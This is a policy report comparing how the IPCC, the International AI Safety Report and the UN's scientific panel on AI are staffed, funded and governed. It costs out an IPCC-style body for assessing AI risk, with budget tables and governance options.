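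Each edition takes about a year. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, when two advisers, Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, started helping Bengio prepare it. Mila's contract was due to start in June, about eight months before publication. Privitera and Mindermann became consultants to the writing team in July, and the translation contract started in September, well before the text was final. The first edition took about fourteen months from the Bletchley summit, but the team also produced the interim report in that time.

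### The members of the UN panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader scope, which includes the benefits of AI and its effects on work, culture and human rights but excludes military uses. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the panel in August 2025, sets its membership at 40 people, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The current terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

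Choosing the members took about five and a half months from the date of the resolution. An open call closed at the end of October 2025 with more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February. About 1.5 per cent of applicants got a place, compared with 18 per cent of the people nominated as authors for AR7. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

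The members are apparently unpaid. The resolution doesn't mention pay, but the website Citizen Portal, in a summary of a UN briefing, reports that an official said members would receive no compensation and would have to give significant personal time. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the UN's description of the members as independent experts serving in a personal capacity.

How much time the 40 members give is not public. For the first report, they held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online, though not everyone would have attended all of them. If each member worked the equivalent of one month full-time, their time would be worth CHF 240,000 to CHF 480,000 in total, at the CHF 6,000 to CHF 12,000 a month used earlier to value IPCC authors' time.

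### Who pays for the UN panel

When the General Assembly founded the AI panel, it gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked the Secretary-General to provide a secretariat "within existing resources", drawing on staff from across the UN, and encouraged voluntary contributions from governments, companies, banks and foundations. The IPCC's members, by contrast, spent months arguing about private money in 2017. The AI panel's founding resolution also requires contributions to be public.

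The panel's first report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropic organisation. The secretariat thanks them for "financial and in-kind contributions" and says the panel could not have done its job without them, so existing UN resources were evidently not enough. The panel's total budget, the amount each donor gave, and the split between cash and other help are not public. Travel is a likely expense. Flying all 40 members to the meeting would have cost CHF 160,000 at the IPCC's standard rate.

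Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised this lack of detail a week after the report came out. They pointed out in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the report doesn't include the amounts given, any conditions attached to the gifts or declarations of the members' own interests. They did not regard this as evidence that donors had influenced the panel. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish those disclosures.

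In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. These ties don't show that anyone changed the text, but that possibility is harder to rule out without knowing the amounts and terms of the gifts, which the UN could publish at very little cost.

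The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, member states didn't want to leave the job to that office alone, so they brought in other UN bodies that work on AI. The staff list in the panel's first report (2026) reflects this compromise.

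| Task | People named | Where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination and support, including the head of the office | 4 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Fundraising and logistics | 2 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Communications | 3 | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
| Rapporteurs | 9 | Five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union |

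The list doesn't show how much of their time these 21 people spend on the panel. Their UN employers presumably pay most of them, with some help from the donors, but who pays for which post is not public. The three drafters answer to the panel on the report's content and to the United Nations University on administrative matters. The staff of the IPCC's support units are in a similar position.

### The first UN report

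The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its report on 1 July. It had to work quickly because the resolution requires it to present its reports at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The first Dialogue began in Geneva on 6 July, so the panel's deadline was fixed before it had any members.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is short for an international assessment. It has 58 pages, including 386 references, while Working Group I's report for AR6 was about forty times as long. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The *Preliminary Report*'s web page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. According to the page, the next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New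 York in May 2027. The panel therefore has about ten months between the two reports, and it also plans to write shorter briefs on particular themes in that time.

Governments do not approve the text. Under the resolution, the General Assembly can hear from the co-chairs and give its views up to twice a year, but it does not vote on the findings, and the United Nations says they are not subject to the Assembly's review or approval. The panel's members agreed only broadly. According to a disclaimer, no member is expected to endorse every point, and Tucker and colleagues complained that the report smooths over disagreements that the panel was supposed to document.

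It is less clear what happens when members can't agree. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments left the panel's rules of procedure out of the resolution because they couldn't agree on a fuller set of principles. In the IPCC, member governments decide such rules in plenary. The AI panel therefore has more freedom, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether it followed its own procedures.

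Some people work on both AI assessments. Besides Bengio, they include Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian professor who sits on both the Safety Report's advisory panel and the UN panel. Mila reports that several of its people contributed to the UN report. The overlap probably helped the UN panel write quickly, since it didn't have to start from nothing, but it also means that the two reports are not fully independent checks on each other.

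### The American position

The United States let the General Assembly adopt the panel's founding resolution by consensus in August 2025, but it openly opposed the panel by the time the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026. The American representative, Lovelace, told the Assembly that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, the Inquirer reported. She also objected to what she saw as a lack of transparency in how the UN had chosen the members.

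The Secretary-General, António Guterres, by contrast, said the panel would let all countries take part in the debate "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, according to Euronews (2026). The Assembly appointed all 40 members, including two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. The two don't represent the US government, so its opposition doesn't remove them from the panel.

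The immediate financial effect on the UN panel was small because the United States was not one of its donors. The IPCC, by contrast, lost both American money and American staff. American decisions could still affect the UN panel, because it relies on the UN's existing staff and the United States is supposed to be the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget.

The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review of UN digital policy at the session that begins in September 2027. Opponents will then have an opportunity to change or end the panel more than a year before its members' terms expire.

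### Funding outside governments

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a charity in Zurich, is funded from non-government sources. It works on standards for auditing AI systems, which means independently checking how they are built and behave. It also surveys experts on the state of public information, and the UN panel's first report cites its 2024 survey. A charity like this doesn't need a UN resolution or a minister's decision to start a project. But it has no right to the help of government staff, and governments have no duty to respond to what it publishes.

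### The bodies compared

The cash figures below are only roughly comparable, because the IPCC's is a year's spending on several reports at once, while the Safety Report's is the value of the contracts for one edition. "Unconfirmed" means the charity's own accounts may contain an answer.

| Body | Yearly cash | Who pays staff | Who pays authors | Government approval | Time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
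| IPCC | CHF 6.9 million spent by the Trust Fund in 2025 | Trust Fund, WMO and UNEP for the Secretariat; mainly host governments for the support units | Their employers; total not public | Yes, line by line for the summaries | 43 months for Working Group I in AR6, from choosing authors to approval |
| International AI Safety Report | £782,820 (about CHF 0.86 million) in contracts for the 2026 edition; secretariat cost not public | Britain | Britain, through Mila, for contracted writers; number and fees not public | No, government nominees comment | About 12 months, from planning to publication |
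| UN scientific panel on AI | Not public | UN bodies, with help from donors; split not public | Apparently unpaid; value of members' time not public | No | Just under 4 months for the preliminary report, from first meeting to release |
| International Panel on the Information Environment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | Unconfirmed |

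## Costing an AI risk assessment on the IPCC's model

The two groups that assessed AI in 2026 have published figures for only part of their spending, so it is hard to say how much money a permanent body would need. The IPCC's standard rates allow a rough estimate.

### A budget for one year

Suppose 100 authors spend a year writing a report on the risks of AI and meet four times. The body running the assessment pays for half of them to travel to each meeting, which makes 200 journeys. It also runs an office the size of the IPCC's Secretariat and one support unit that costs as much as Japan paid for the inventory task force's unit.

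| Item | Basis | CHF |
|---|---|---|
| Author meetings | 200 journeys at CHF 4,000, plus 17% | 936,000 |
| Secretariat | IPCC budget for 2026 | 3,181,139 |
| Support unit | Japan's payment for 2024 | 990,930 |
| Total | | 5,108,069 |

The meetings account for less than a fifth of this, so holding more or fewer of them changes the total only modestly.

| Author meetings | Paid journeys | Meetings (CHF million) | Total (CHF million) |
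|---|---|---|---|
| Six in person | 300 | 1.40 | 5.58 |
| Four in person | 200 | 0.94 | 5.11 |
| Two in person, two online | 100 | 0.47 | 4.64 |
| One in person, three online | 50 | 0.23 | 4.41 |
| Four online | 0 | 0 | 4.17 |
| Four in person, with travel paid for all 100 authors | 400 | 1.87 | 6.04 |

The online figures are slightly too low, since virtual meetings still cost some money. The in-person figures are probably too high. If only 73 per cent of the supported authors travelled, as at the recent IPCC meetings, the four meetings would cost about CHF 680,000.

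Halving the office would save CHF 1.59 million, more than moving every meeting online. The IPCC's office serves 195 governments and several reports at once, so a body with one report could probably manage with a smaller one. But a body without a parent organisation would have to pay rent and at least CHF 300,000 for the two senior posts that WMO and UNEP cover for the IPCC.

Working quickly also saves cash. If the same authors spread their four meetings over three years, roughly as IPCC authors do, the office and the support unit would also have to run for three years, and the report would cost CHF 13.5 million.

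The estimate leaves out the cost of involving governments. A single five-day session for them to approve a summary would add CHF 830,000, nearly as much as all the author meetings. The estimate also leaves out everything the IPCC gets for free, which an AI body might not get on the same terms.

### Evidence that companies hold

IPCC authors review research that others have paid for and published. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, says that the IPCC and similar bodies rely mostly on public and academic research, whereas an assessment of AI has to find a way to include industry.

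AI companies run many of the important tests on their own models and decide which results to release. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they withhold. The results they do publish can also dominate an assessment. The UN panel warns in its first report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Yet Tucker and colleagues object that the report's claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is growing. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

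One way round the problem is to ask the companies for unpublished results. Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023), in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, envisaged a panel that would protect corporate intellectual property so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. This would give the panel's authors more material but make their report harder to check. IPCC reviewers can ask to see any source that isn't peer-reviewed, and a company is unlikely to let reviewers see its confidential tests.

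A possible compromise is to let authors read confidential results but cite only published ones. Companies could still hide their worst results from the public, but an author who had seen them would know not to write a reassuring sentence. The body would need secure systems and perhaps two staff to manage the files. The two staff would cost about CHF 300,000 a year, based on the average for an IPCC Secretariat post.

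### Experts who work for the companies

Most IPCC authors work for universities and public institutes, but many of the people who know the newest AI systems best work for the companies that sell them. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now writes for the Council on Foreign Relations. He adds that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees.

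Excluding company staff would be simple, but it would only partly solve the problem. Industry also funds much of the AI research done outside companies, so a professor may have an interest in the findings too. The authors would also lose colleagues who understand how the systems work. An AI body could instead use company staff only as contributing authors, who aren't responsible for the chapter.

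Pay is another difficulty. One day a week for a year is about 2.4 months of full-time work. At the CHF 6,000 to CHF 12,000 a month used earlier for IPCC authors, 100 authors' time would be worth CHF 1.4 million to CHF 2.9 million. If each author cost an employer CHF 36,000 a month, three times the higher figure, it would be worth CHF 8.6 million. The CHF 36,000 figure is an assumption to show the effect of company pay, not a published rate.

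On the same assumption, a company that lent ten authors would be giving CHF 864,000 worth of work to an assessment of its own products. This is close to the cost of all the author meetings. A limit on companies' cash gifts would therefore not cover most of what these companies could contribute.

AI companies can also hire lead authors away from universities partway through a report, which gives those authors a new interest to declare. One declaration at the start therefore isn't enough. Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle declarations. The European Medicines Agency publishes them in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. For the UN panel, they recommend full publication, its own review committee, and rules on when members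 must step aside.

Checking experts for conflicts of interest is cheap. The IPCC budgeted CHF 15,000 for advice on such conflicts in 2026. Adding one full-time member of staff would bring the cost to about CHF 164,000, or 3 per cent of the worked budget. Finding enough experts who have nothing to declare is harder than paying for the checks.

### Reporting every year

AI moves too fast for a cycle as long as the IPCC's. Tucker and colleagues recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce compelled the AI company Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Authors who met four times a year would have missed the episode between meetings.

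Most proposals therefore call for at least one report a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggests an annual report based on reports that working groups produce every six months, with further updates. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, but these go through less scientific scrutiny. Oweke points out that the long cycles of the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, leave time for extensive review.

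Volunteers would struggle because the work would never stop. By the earlier estimate, an IPCC author gives between two and eight months of full-time work over 38 months, or between 5 and 21 per cent of their time. Doing the same amount of work every year would take between 17 and 67 per cent, and few universities would donate two thirds of a professor's time each year.

An annual report would have to be much shorter, as the UN panel's first one was. The body could also alternate between two teams of 100 authors, each with two years to write a report. Each author's workload would fall by half, and travel costs would stay the same because each team would hold only two of its four meetings a year. But two reports would always be in progress, which might require a second support unit at about CHF 1 million a year. Each report would also rest partly on old evidence, because it would take two years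 to write.

Britain dealt with the time pressure by paying a small team to do much of the work on the International AI Safety Report. This seems the most realistic way to produce a full report every year, but it also gives whoever funds the team political leverage, because they can withdraw the money.

### Testing models as well as reading about them

An AI body that, like the IPCC, did no research of its own could check a company's claim that a model is safe only if someone independent had already tested the model.

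Suleyman and colleagues wanted a network of national safety institutes to do the research, and their panel to develop new benchmarks and help produce agreed measures where none existed. Even this role for the panel goes beyond most of what the IPCC does.

A testing team of ten people, each paid CHF 12,000 a month, would cost CHF 1.44 million a year in salaries. The team would also need computing power and access to the models. It would have to compete with the AI companies for staff, and if that raised pay to CHF 36,000 a month, salaries alone would come to CHF 4.32 million a year, over four fifths of the worked budget.

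Governments that test models have started with much larger sums. In April 2023 Britain announced £100 million in initial funding for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. That is about CHF 110 million, more than 20 times the worked budget of CHF 5 million a year. The British money was to start a programme that covered more than testing, so it is a poor guide to the price of one test, but an international body with the worked budget could not do comparable work.

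Leaving the testing to governments would be far cheaper. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an arrangement in which countries collect and analyse most of the data and the UN collates their reports, asking for more where necessary. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks this way, and the UN agencies for civil aviation and nuclear energy rely on similar national assessments. Governments would cover the cost from their national budgets, much as they do the IPCC's staffing costs.

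Few governments can run such tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists AI safety institutes or similar bodies in the United States, Japan, the EU, Canada, France and Singapore, as well as Britain. Most other countries would have to trust those results, and a government proud of its AI industry may be as reluctant as the companies to report a dangerous flaw. It would help if institutes in two or three countries tested the same model and published their results separately.

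The next table gives a price for each item that the basic budget leaves out.

| Addition | Basis | CHF million a year |
|---|---|---|
| A small paid writing team, with design and proofreading | Britain's £720,000 contract for the 2026 AI Safety Report | 0.79 |
| Or one day a week from all 100 authors | CHF 6,000–12,000 a month | 1.44–2.88 |
| Conflict-of-interest checks | One average IPCC post, plus the 2026 budget for advice | 0.16 |
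| Translation | Britain's £62,820 contract of 2025 | 0.07 |
| Government approval | One five-day session at the IPCC's 2025 rates | 0.83 |
| Ten testers | CHF 12,000 a month, without computing | 1.44 |

With the small writing team, conflict checks and translation, the budget comes to about CHF 6.1 million. If the body pays all 100 authors at the higher rate and adds everything else, the budget comes to CHF 10.5 million, about twice the basic estimate. That is only slightly more than the 2027 budget that the IPCC's members passed in December 2026. These amounts are small for a government. Persuading governments to keep paying is harder, and so is finding authors and evidence that the public will trust.

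### Proposals and objections

The idea of an IPCC for AI attracted serious attention in 2023. In July, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI, modelled on the IPCC, IPBES and the panel that assesses damage to the ozone layer. Its experts would review subjects ranging from dangerous uses of advanced systems to the effect of regulation on innovation.

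Suleyman and colleagues published their proposal in October, days before the Bletchley summit. They wanted a panel focused on safety and security, with no power to regulate. The seven authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They said the panel needed a stable funding base for "complete analytic independence", but left the source of the money for later discussion.

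The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made the sharpest objection. Its *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* argues that IPCC reports are too pessimistic, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can stack the author teams with people who share their views. It also warns that an AI panel could grow into a body that approves models before they go on sale. James Broughel, a senior fellow at the institute, made the same case against Schmidt when Schmidt endorsed an IPCC for AI at a forum in Washington.

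The charge about author teams is partly right, since some governments do favour "friendly" candidates, though the IPCC's Bureau makes the final choice. The UN went further for its AI panel by having three of its bodies review the open applications, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The fear that a licensing system will gradually develop is harder to answer, because governments could later amend a founding text that ruled one out. Still, the IPCC has been reporting for over thirty years without gaining any power to regulate emissions.

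Conformity is a more serious risk for AI than for climate change because the experts agree on less. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, which are the ones that worry many supporters of a panel. It proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, run pilots that borrow from the IPCC's process. This could save on travel, since many of the researchers already attend. However, many of them work for AI companies, and governments might ignore a result they had no part in.

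Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel's reports to set out competing views, say how confident the panel is in each finding, and explain what counts as consensus. This adds little expense beyond the authors' time. Readers who want a single answer won't like it, but *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* suggests that even agreeing on what nobody knows would help decision-makers.

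Researchers also disagree about how much an assessment should cover. In 2024 work with the Carnegie Endowment on scientific assessments of AI risks, Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis recommended that a UN panel cover benefits as well as risks so that more countries would take part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that they also wanted to involve policymakers, as the IPCC does. Other researchers prefer to continue the AI Safety Report, which focuses more narrowly on the risks of advanced systems.

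One objection to a broad assessment is that it takes authors away from the most dangerous risks. It would also cost more, since a second group of 100 authors with its own support unit would add CHF 1.9 million a year. But for a country with no AI industry, a report on jobs, schools and languages may be the only reason to join. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell studied the IPCC to inform a new panel on drug-resistant infections. They identified two things to settle early: how to get people to act on the findings, and how to let poorer countries take part meaningfully. Both are reasons for a broader report, or at least one whose subjects poorer countries have helped to choose.

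Oweke reports that during the negotiations on the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a modest role in overseeing it and a larger one in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel. Oweke thinks a panel needs some distance from governments to be credible, but that governments will find its reports irrelevant if it has no connection with them.

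The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a council would review it. The council could add footnotes recording dissent, or change the wording if two thirds of its members agreed. It would aim to approve the whole report by consensus, but the support of two thirds would be enough.

This would stop one country from holding up a report. But IPCC scientists must accept every change to a summary, whereas under the Oxford plan a large majority might rewrite a sentence that the experts think is right. The plan would be safer if the experts kept a veto over factual statements. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the IPCC's worst independence problem, so they would probably not want the council to change the wording at all.

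In September 2026, participants in the workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) returned to the idea. They liked that the IPCC draws on many independently developed models and has one body to bring the results together, but recognised its well-known limits. They expected developers to put pressure on a similar body for AI, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical incentives to present the risks of their systems conservatively. The body would need protection from this pressure without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation, which the paper treats as a political problem at least as much as a technical one. The workshop also suggested a neutral centre where companies could quickly share information about risks, which might supply some of the missing evidence if companies chose to use it.

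### Choices that the IPCC's record suggests

A new body could try to avoid fundraising by relying on a parent organisation, as the UN's AI panel was meant to do. According to the United Nations, a journalist told Secretary-General António Guterres at a press conference that the UN had no resources for the panel and might run out of money in July. Guterres replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of global interest. The panel did find donors, but Oweke points out that UN bodies compete with one another for a shrinking pool of donations. That is a good reason to give a panel its own money.

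Several governments could share the support unit. With three equal hosts, each would pay about CHF 330,000 a year, and if one left, the unit would lose a third of its money. Working Group III lost nine tenths of its staff when a single American agency ended a contract. Sharing would probably require an extra manager, at about CHF 150,000, and would make the office slower. It may also make confidential evidence harder to get, because a company that trusts one government with its test results may not trust all three.

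Multi-year pledges cost the recipient nothing. At the Panel's session in Lima, the IPCC's Chair asked for continued, predictable funding over several years, and the Secretariat repeated the request in Bangkok. The IPCC's experience with such pledges is encouraging. Germany promised CHF 1.42 million in 2011 and paid it in four equal instalments, and France and Denmark kept the larger promises they made in 2018.

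The IPCC then recorded only about CHF 0.6 million from France in 2023 and again in 2024, roughly half of each earlier instalment, and by June 2025 Denmark had made no new contribution. A new body should therefore ask donors to stagger their pledges so that the pledges don't all end with the same report. Even governments that can make such pledges may change their minds after an election.

A reserve gives the body time to react. The IPCC wants to keep a closing-down reserve equal to 57 per cent of its expected 2026 spending. At the same ratio, the worked AI budget would need a reserve of about CHF 2.9 million. Saving that over four years would add CHF 0.73 million, or 14 per cent, to each year's budget. Donors may object to giving money that will sit in a bank, so the rules should fix the size of the reserve and when the body can spend it.

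A limit on any one donor's share would make the body less dependent on that donor, but could lose it a lot of money. Under a limit of 25 per cent, the ceiling in the IPCC's abandoned 1996 scale, the IPCC could have accepted only CHF 0.81 million from the United States in 2016, given what the others paid, and would have turned away CHF 1.16 million. It might be better to put anything above the limit into the reserve, so that the body could accept a large gift without relying on it for the yearly budget.

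Such a limit wouldn't prevent influence, since a donor who gives 20 per cent can still attach conditions. Tucker and colleagues recommend pooling contributions, so that no government's money pays for a particular part of the work, and publishing the amounts and terms. Pooling might put off donors who want to pay for something specific, such as the governments that support Working Group III's office in Malaysia. Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a panel that warns about the concentration of AI power. The UN has since acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to Ahmed.

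The last choice is how to pass a budget. The Oxford plan's two-thirds vote applies to reports, but a new body could use it for its budget too. It would cost nothing, and neither Saudi Arabia nor India could have blocked the IPCC's budget alone under such a rule. But donors have good reason to worry about it, because members that have never contributed could pass a budget against the wishes of every government that has. Two thirds of the IPCC's 195 members is 130, and 133 have never paid anything.

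The body could require a second majority, made up of members that together provide at least half the money. That would protect the donors, but if there were only a few large donors, two or three of them could block the budget together.

A simpler rule would let the previous year's budget continue until members agree on a new one. The IPCC's 2026 budget of CHF 12.06 million would have covered everything its members eventually approved for 2027. A government that wants to stop new work could still partly succeed by refusing to agree, since the old budget might not fund that work. But staff would keep their jobs and authors could book flights. Governments would have to write such a rule into the founding text, because once a body decides by consensus, any member that benefits from blocking the budget can also block the reform.
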